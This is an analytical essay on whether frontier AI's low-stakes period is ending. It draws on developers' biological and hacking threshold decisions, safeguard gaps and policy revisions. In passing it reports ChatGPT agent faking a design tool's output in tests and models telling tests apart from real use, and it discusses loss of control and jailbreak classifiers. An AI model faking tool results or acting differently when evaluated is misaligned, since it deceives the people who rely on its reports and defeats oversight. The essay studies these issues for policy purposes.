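# Is the low-stakes period for frontier AI already ending? The evidence

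## The low-stakes window and the signs that it is closing

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have been writing rules for the most capable AI systems while knowing rather little about the dangers the rules should prevent. The rules include laws in California, New York and the European Union, and companies' own policies. Some supporters defend the rules as a first attempt. They expect mistakes and hope to correct them while AI systems can do only limited harm.

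The *low-stakes window* is the period in which that hope is reasonable because failures of AI systems, and of the rules for them, are still small enough for people to notice and repair. It becomes a *rehearsal period* when people use it to try out rules, watch how they work and correct them before the rules have to prevent a catastrophe.

*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples in March 2025, but newer models have long since overtaken both. *Safeguards*, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and customer vetting, limit what users or the model itself can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer says it will apply stronger protections.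 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve developers with published policies of this general kind. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer can no longer enforce safeguards on it or take it back.

### Why rules need a rehearsal

Evidence about advanced AI is scarce partly because the systems change faster than researchers can study their effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an evidence dilemma. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The scientific panel whose first findings the UN (2026) released in July also warned that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act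 on it.

Early rules also go wrong in ways that their drafters do not foresee. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei draws on his experience as chief executive of Anthropic, which has had its own safety policy since 2023. He writes that a fixed list of requirements for future models can easily send 95% of the effort into items that turn out to matter very little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks (the figure is illustrative). A company can rewrite such a list much more easily than a legislature can. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a legal cut-off based on the computing power used in training soon covers many more models than legislators intended, and that computing power may be a poor proxy for the harms they had in mind.

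Mistakes like these are tolerable if someone finds them in time. Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its policy in February, more than two years after the first, citing shortcomings it had found in the policy. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a faster correction. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model that could work on one task for a long time, and observed failures of kinds that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Although this is OpenAI's own account, it describes what a rehearsal should look like.

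The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already given "low stakes" an exact meaning in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), for a different purpose. Christiano wanted to isolate one part of the problem of training AI to do what people want. Picture a system that makes a long series of decisions while its developers keep retraining it on the results. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can retrain the system on what happened. The product ρk is then the damage that the system can do before anyone corrects it. The situation is low-stakes when ρk is small relative to everything at stake. Given a good measure of the system's performance, its total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that behaved well throughout, should then grow no faster than a multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the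 average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. (For neural networks this is a heuristic argument; the proof covers only simpler cases.)

Christiano's formula can be applied by analogy to legislation, though he was not writing about it. For a rule, ρ is the most damage that one failure can do, and k is how much happens before somebody notices the failure and amends the rule. The window can therefore close if AI systems become able to do more damage, or if they change so quickly that a legislature working at its usual speed corrects a rule only after people have stopped using the models it covers.

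Christiano also warned that even when no single decision can do much harm, a situation can deteriorate through many small steps that people do not understand. The low-stakes period can serve as a rehearsal only if people can see the failures, which may be getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

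Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that rules for technology that does not yet exist have immediate drawbacks, while their benefits come later, if at all. In his account, warnings about AI-designed pathogens led some decision-makers to see the danger as more urgent than the evidence supported, and the people who had issued the warnings lost credibility. The failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, left behind an organised opposition. Leicht would have spent the early years building institutions, such as the government institutes that test AI models.

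This is a good objection, because legislators can amend a bad clause more easily than advocates can regain a reputation for accuracy. Early rules have fared better than Leicht feared, with California, New York and Illinois all passing laws on frontier AI since 2024. But Amodei describes these as transparency laws, which mainly require developers to disclose what they do, and Leicht's concern was that much stronger, binding regulation would be premature. Leicht also conceded that his case weakens if dangerous abilities arrive in sudden jumps, without smaller harms as warnings, and the case for rehearsal weakens for the same reason.

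### From gradual release to a closing window

The idea of a low-stakes window entered the debate as an argument for releasing products. In 2023 OpenAI set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It proposed to release successively more powerful systems and learn from each, to minimise the situations in which society would have only one chance to get things right. It argued that gradual release would give institutions time to adapt and put regulation in place, and would let people work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, for instance because releases were empowering malicious actors, but it did not explain how anyone would recognise the shift.

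The plan assumes that today's systems resemble tomorrow's closely enough for developers to learn something about the later ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states this assumption. It says that if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. If AGI arrives in a single leap, they can only practise for it by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI placed its initial decision to withhold GPT-2, its 2019 language model, in this second category. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company, disagreed. According to Fortune (2025), he held that OpenAI had been practising gradual deployment all along, because it released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one. On that view, OpenAI was being cautious and learning from release at the same time.

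In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". Anthropic judged that frontier models still gave relatively little help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing software and internet tools offered, but that this help was growing rapidly. It also presented company safety policies as a prototype for regulation, which is the rehearsal idea in other words. When the eighteen months ran out in April 2026, the United States had state laws on frontier AI but no federal law.

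Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and it appeared in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues draw a lesson about timing from the internet, whose early designers built it for a small community of trusted users. Researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became a commercial network, it was too late to secure its foundations. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers can do most to limit harm in early windows, and that such windows "do not remain open indefinitely".

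The Morris worm is a less comforting example than it looks. It was just the kind of visible, survivable failure that a rehearsal depends on, yet policymakers responded to the incident without reforming the system. A low-stakes window gives people a chance to learn, but they may not take it.

Bommasani and colleagues do not say when the low-stakes period will end. They report that some experts think the danger from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control is decades away, while others believe society-wide harm could arise within a few months. They also write that, between their March 2025 draft and the final text in June, evidence grew that models contribute both to the risk of novices obtaining weapons of mass destruction and to concerns about loss of control. Much of that evidence came from developers' own test reports.

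In 2026 executives at AI companies began to write as if the early, low-stakes period were ending. Amodei explained that Anthropic had at first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, and he called for compulsory testing and for government to have the power to block dangerous models. On September 9 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wrote that policymakers face "a closing window" for durable safeguards because AI may outpace the institutions that govern it, adapting the image from a similar argument about a "defenders window" in computer security. He cited the abilities of OpenAI's model Astra, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist.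 He asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and accepted that "no first step will be perfect".

Lehane's statement is evidence of what OpenAI believes, or wants legislators to believe, and only indirectly of how dangerous its models are. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which rules pass, and Lehane gives neither a date nor a measure by which an outsider could tell that the window had closed. But OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day, including some it had previously declined to endorse, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. Asking for binding rules on itself is not the most convenient position for a company to take, which gives the statement some credibility.

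People use "window" for two different things. Leicht and Amodei mostly mean a political window, a time when legislators are willing to act. The low-stakes window is the time when failures do little harm. One can easily open as the other closes, because evidence of serious danger makes legislators attentive and is also a reason to think that failures are becoming more harmful. Amodei counts clear evidence of risk among the things that made policymakers so receptive in 2026. An open political window therefore doesn't show that there is plenty of time left for trial and error.

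### Four signs of closing

Since none of these authors offers a test, it helps to separate four things that would each count as a sign that the low-stakes window is closing:

1. A dangerous ability exists in at least one model.
2. People can use that ability without safeguards.
3. Severe harm occurs, or people narrowly avoid it.
4. People can no longer reverse the failures.

These signs may not appear at the same time. Suppose a developer builds a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and gives it only to a few dozen vetted security firms, which use it to find and fix weaknesses. The ability exists from the first day, but months may pass before anyone can misuse it, because an attacker would have to pass the vetting under false pretenses, steal the model, get around its safeguards or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. During those months the developer can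 still find and fix mistakes in its vetting. But this interval will end. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to increasingly approach today's frontier.

The signs may not appear in the order listed, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of open-weight models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model has therefore made a mistake it cannot undo, perhaps long before anyone is harmed. A model with all its safeguards in place could also cause severe harm by taking a damaging action that no user requested.

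Some signs are also stronger evidence than others. Dangerous ability is the earliest sign and the weakest, since an attacker may never use a model that could help them. Severe harm would be the hardest to dispute, but anyone who waits for it loses the chance to practice while the stakes are low. The absence of severe harm is difficult to interpret, because we would expect it if the models were fairly harmless, but also if they were dangerous and the safeguards were holding.

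### Different dates for different dangers

The window may close at different times for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Amodei thinks the risk from hacking is already present, biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from autonomous AI may come not long after.

The evidence also differs from field to field. Bengio and colleagues, whose sources run up to December 2025, found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, though they could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. They had less evidence on biology. Several developers, including Anthropic with its ASL-3 protections, had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make weapons. It remained unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still held novices back.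 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

Whether people can repair a failure matters most for a rehearsal, and the three fields differ sharply in this respect. After a break-in, engineers can often close the hole and restore the system, though they cannot make stolen data secret again. Severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, as Amodei notes, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far larger. In Christiano's terms, ρ is greater, so the same delay in correcting a rule does more harm. Loss of control is the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". There may be no recovery from such a failure, so regulators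 would have to learn from lesser incidents, such as the failures that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, and hope that the lessons apply.

The low-stakes period may therefore end at different times for different dangers, which would complicate rules that cover several at once. Amodei's proposed testing regime would examine each powerful model for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. In that case, the hacking provisions of such a law might have to work the first time, while regulators still had time to correct the rest.

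## Developers' decisions on biological weapons thresholds

A severe biological attack would be among the hardest failures to repair, so it matters when AI models become able to help with one. Outsiders can see when a company decides that a model needs stronger protections, but they cannot directly observe when a model gains this ability, because companies run the most sensitive tests themselves and withhold many of the details. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided to strengthen protections in 2025, eight weeks apart, and neither was sure that its model was dangerous.

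### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy pairs levels of dangerous ability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding them against opportunistic theft. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the next level, ASL-3, is for models that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as a basic background but put no number on "significantly".

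Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 before any test had shown that it was necessary. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 was sufficient. But that model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold or cross it. It decided to give its next top model the stronger protections whatever the tests showed. It wanted them in place before they were needed, and it wanted to start early because it expected to revise them.

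The tests of Claude Opus 4 then gave Anthropic more reason for concern. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers said its performance differed in kind from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested in the same period, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

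On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read each request and each answer as it appears and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting that reliably get past all of a model's defenses. Its biosecurity advisers had said that a would-be attacker would mostly need help with long processes over many conversations, so a single leaked fact would matter little. Anthropic also used slower monitoring of past conversations, rewarded people who reported jailbreaks, and gave exemptions to vetted organizations. It aimed to fix any newly found weakness within days or weeks.

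ASL-3 also protects the model's weights, the parameters that a thief could run without any safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing. The controls target criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic did not claim they would stop a determined government.

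The most important statement in the same announcement for dating the low-stakes period is that Anthropic had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Its policy requires the higher level of protection when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 fell under the second condition. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up.

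### ChatGPT agent

A month before its decision, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) that it expected coming models to reach High, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a High model could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create a threat. The company's best model at the time, o3, was still below that level. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier. But it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

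ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks, followed on July 17. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the system as High and switch on the matching safeguards, though it admitted that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

Mixed test results explain the hesitation. OpenAI asked its models to find the errors in 108 laboratory protocols. A version of ChatGPT agent without trained refusals did best, but it scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On a set of 350 virology problems, it did no better than older models. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, saw clearer progress. The agent answered four of the ten very hard questions SecureBio chose, which depend on searching the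 scientific literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. The agent also partly completed a task on obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control. But when it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend a few hours each with the agent. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skill and judgment. The agent also made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI could reasonably have kept the agent below High on this evidence.

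OpenAI decided otherwise because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High threshold, and it believed that several recent improvements, each of which looked minor, could together push a model past it. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one may never find a step large enough to count as crossing the threshold.

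### What the dates measure

A company can apply strong protections once it has shown that a model is dangerous, or once it can no longer show that the model is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both made decisions of the second kind, called *precautionary decisions*, which can come much earlier. Suppose a company's estimate of the chance that its newest model could help a novice build a weapon rises steadily from 1% to 90% over two years (the figures are invented). The company might apply protections at 10%, a few months in, if it acts when it can no longer rule out the danger, but might not apply them until the end of the two years if it waits for proof. The date of a precautionary decision therefore marks when a developer lost confidence that its model was safe, which may be well before the dangerous ability exists.

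Developers can also lose confidence because their tests become too easy to be informative. On OpenAI's virology problems, even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored above the human average of 40%, so the same result from a later model would not show much. Anthropic noted that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. A company ready to release a model may then apply the protections simply because it hasn't finished testing.

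The date could also be too late, though this is less likely. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might reveal abilities its testers missed. If so, a model could have had the ability while its developer was still confident it did not.

The two decisions of 2025 are rather weak evidence that a dangerous ability exists, which would be the first sign that the low-stakes period is closing. They are better evidence that in the same summer two leading developers, each relying on its own tests, could no longer confidently rule it out. The decisions also show the low-stakes period serving as a rehearsal, since Anthropic expected its first version of ASL-3 to be imperfect and hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug it" while little depended on the result.

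### From "cannot rule out" to "has"

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds some way below them. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of certain weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold for the framework's first chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level. It too added safeguards as a precaution. Reaching an alert threshold is weaker evidence of danger than reaching a critical capability level, because Google DeepMind deliberately designs the alert to come early.

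OpenAI has since extended the High rating to its cheaper, faster products. The news site Tokenfeed reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first "Instant" model to receive it for both biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic's wording on the amateur threshold, which it now calls CB-1, became more definite between June and September 2026. In June it launched one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treated Mythos 5 as having passed because the model gave specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time. By September 1, Anthropic had dropped that qualification. It judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model "has CB-1 capabilities",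 and explained that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out the ability to help amateurs in this way, and a little over fifteen months later it said that the ability was there. If the later judgment is right, the first model with this ability appeared between the two statements, or possibly earlier. The judgment is one company's opinion of its own product, and experiments in which novices try the work themselves are a more direct test. But it is a positive finding, which neither company was prepared to make in 2025.

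Both companies also have a higher threshold. Anthropic's, CB-2, covers new weapons made by capable teams, while CB-1 covers known weapons made by amateurs. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The model was still poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors. Even so, Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances, and that in a few areas it might already replace a world-class expert. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 in September, "with some uncertainty", and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

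OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the company's higher level, but the finding concerned hacking (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced that a model has passed its higher biological threshold.

### How the safeguards have fared

If models now have the lower ability, safeguards matter more than they did in 2025. The second sign that the low-stakes period is ending would be that people can use a dangerous ability without safeguards, and Anthropic has arranged its releases to prevent this. When Fable 5 launched, new classifiers screened for advanced biology requests and routed them to an older, weaker model. The arrangement continues in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), where anyone can use Fable but biomedical research organizations must apply for access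 to Mythos.

Anthropic favored broad coverage over precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and soon found that it had blocked too much. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Legitimate and dangerous research are hard to tell apart. In explaining the change, Anthropic pointed to captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and warned that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

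Another mistake, a gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, lasted much longer. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers from its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for contractors' traffic for eleven months.

People notice an overly strict filter much sooner than a missing one, because scientists complain when it refuses their legitimate questions. In Christiano's terms, the delay k before a correction is short for errors that annoy customers and can be long for those that let dangerous requests through. The eleven-month gap was long for this industry, since Anthropic released three versions of its top model between June and November 2026. But there is no sign that anyone used the gap to do harm, and Anthropic disclosed it, so this was the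 sort of failure that a rehearsal period is supposed to allow.

Theft is a more serious gap. Anthropic wrote in June that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority. Its confidence on this point rests partly on what it thinks governments want, which its tests cannot measure.

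### Are the companies exaggerating?

One reason to distrust these decisions is that developers know that calling a model dangerous can also advertise how capable it is. OpenAI began its June 2025 warning with drug discovery and ended it by predicting that safety and security would be attractive sectors for investors. Press coverage can add to the impression of danger. Fortune reported that OpenAI's next models might enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents, while OpenAI's definition of High concerns novices with basic relevant training. Outsiders can rarely check developers' claims, because developers run many of the tests on unreleased versions of their models and keep some questions secret.

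I think this objection has some force against the warnings but much less against the decisions, because filters burden a company in ways that warnings don't. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked innocent questions. Its 2026 classifiers sent paying biologists to a weaker model, which is hard to explain as promotion of the flagship product. The companies also published results that make poor advertising, including the faked tool output and the expert opinion that ChatGPT agent's errors could waste months of work.

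Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 also count against the exaggeration theory. If the company mainly wanted to advertise its models' power, it could have declared the threshold crossed in June, September or November 2026, but it declined each time. That does not prove that its judgments were accurate. Crossing a threshold brings burdens and awkward questions that a company might prefer to avoid, which raises the suspicion that Anthropic understated its models' capabilities.

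### Do the thresholds move?

The opposite suspicion is that companies redefine a threshold when a model is about to reach it. This is worth taking seriously because Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed what a threshold commits the company to. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risk acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that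 this situation had not yet arisen.

This argument has some merit, since an attacker will presumably use whichever model is least protected. But a promise made in advance is most useful once keeping it requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to make that sacrifice. It kept some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

The second change was to the definition of CB-2 itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated weapons threshold among the policy changes since February. The new wording was in force by version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, two weeks before Anthropic launched Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the new wording with explanatory notes.

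| | Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps people make and use a weapon | Replaces scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to new weapons |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
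| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None stated | What the team could do with the best AI of 2023 |

Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the February wording, which covered models that could "significantly help threat actors". But the old text also required a potential catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not say whether Mythos 5 could contribute to one. The old wording would probably have made it harder to argue that the model fell below the threshold.

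The revision loosened the threshold in some ways but tightened it in others. It lowered the scale of harm that counts, which makes the threshold easier to reach. It also fixed the comparison at 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a company could go on reporting small differences indefinitely, as long as each new model added only a little to what its predecessors already offered. The new text is also more specific about who the weapon-makers are and what the model must do for them, which gives outsiders more specific claims to dispute.

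Anthropic also did much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Under both versions, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses once a model passes this threshold. The new biology classifiers on Fable 5 did roughly that. The finding of "not crossed" mainly spared Anthropic an awkward comparison with its advice to the rest of the industry. For models past the threshold, it recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed, and it had just admitted that a state might well steal Mythos 5.

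Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI companies' safety documents, predicted this general pattern in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He expects a leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to add protections if a model looks dangerous without technically crossing it. He thinks the new CB-2 definition describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route to a weapon. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions. But he points out that the original idea was to agree in advance what would happen at each threshold, and he thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to rewrite a rule when it is about to apply to a model.

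This limits what we can infer from the absence of a CB-2 finding. Good judgment by a company's staff may keep people safe for now, but legislators cannot write it into law, and outsiders cannot use it to tell when the low-stakes period ends. Anthropic's descriptions of what its models can do are more useful for that purpose than its yes-or-no verdicts, and they became steadily more worrying between 2025 and 2026.

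The verdicts would be more useful if Anthropic said what result would change them. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the company depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labor. Their results are hard to compare. In June, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5 had done 72.5 days' work in 16 hours. In November, the estimate for the stronger Mythos 5.2 was 15 days, because the task was different. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the newer model was probably still below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have put it above. He expects a model to become suddenly more capable at some point, and doubts that these tests will catch the change in advance.

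## Developers' decisions on hacking thresholds

OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology in July 2025 but did not do the same for hacking until February 2026. By September, OpenAI had announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical in hacking, a level that none of its models had reached in biology. This time OpenAI had found that the model reached the level, whereas its 2025 biology decisions were precautionary.

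### From forecast to finding

The thresholds rely on two terms from computer security. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had no days to fix it. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw, for example to take over a computer. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and an attacker who wants to use a new flaw needs both.

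On December 10, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It defined a High model as one that can build working zero-day exploits against well-defended remote systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and OpenAI expected the trend to continue. The comparison may overstate how fast its models were improving in general, because Codex models are built for programming.

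The forecast soon proved right. In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six months later, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. That August 7 statement was a precautionary decision like those of 2025. OpenAI replaced it with a positive finding on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

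A model counts as Critical in hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A model can be rated High for helping a human attacker, but both conditions for a Critical rating describe a model that does most or all of the work itself.

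Anthropic took more than fifteen months, and several new models, to go from "cannot rule out" to "has" on amateur weapons-making. OpenAI took 25 days to do the same on hacking, with a single model. Hacking is also much easier to test, so the difference doesn't show that hacking ability grows many times faster. A company can give a model a copy of a real web browser and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so OpenAI uses stand-ins. In one, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to predict how well three bat coronaviruses would enter cells with receptors from various mammals. It scored well below OpenAI's warning level, but OpenAI admitted that it was hard to know where to set that level. Hacking may have overtaken biology partly because dangerous hacking is easier for developers to recognise.

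### What Astra did in the tests

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running the code in web pages, when given a description of each flaw. Astra scored 100%, even when OpenAI allowed it the least time to reason. This is OpenAI's most striking score but also its least informative. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these old flaws in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and exploited that instead.

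OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than the company's previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. During the tests, it also discovered and used two zero-days. These discoveries are more relevant to the Critical threshold than the scores, since both sets of problems start from flaws that somebody has already found.

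The expert-led assessments most closely matched the threshold's wording. OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra the source code of widely used, well-protected software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find a way in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the specialists then noticed that their copy lacked some protections in the version people use. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed no more than 12 hours to develop an attack on the operating system.

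Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly a third of the cost per success. Its successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

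A stricter reader of the criteria could have kept Astra at High instead of Critical. The first Critical condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described its own successes against only two in any detail. Its announcement also did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met.

The dispute matters less here than it did for ChatGPT agent in biology, however. Working without human guidance, Astra produced an attack on the current version of a widely used browser in less than two days. That is a dangerous ability whichever level it belongs to. The evidence is also easier to check than most of what developers publish, because OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of the software, who would know if they were not real. (OpenAI has not named the products publicly, since people may still be running unrepaired versions.)

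### Anthropic's restricted release

Five months before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic decided not to sell the public a model with worrying hacking skills. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic offered it only through *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), a programme for defending important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Fortune (2026) reported that about 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

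Anthropic justified the restriction by what the model could do rather than by a formal threshold. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), its researchers wrote that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The software developer Simon Willison repeated these claims in a blog post whose title said the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (2026), and he expected other models to gain such abilities before long.

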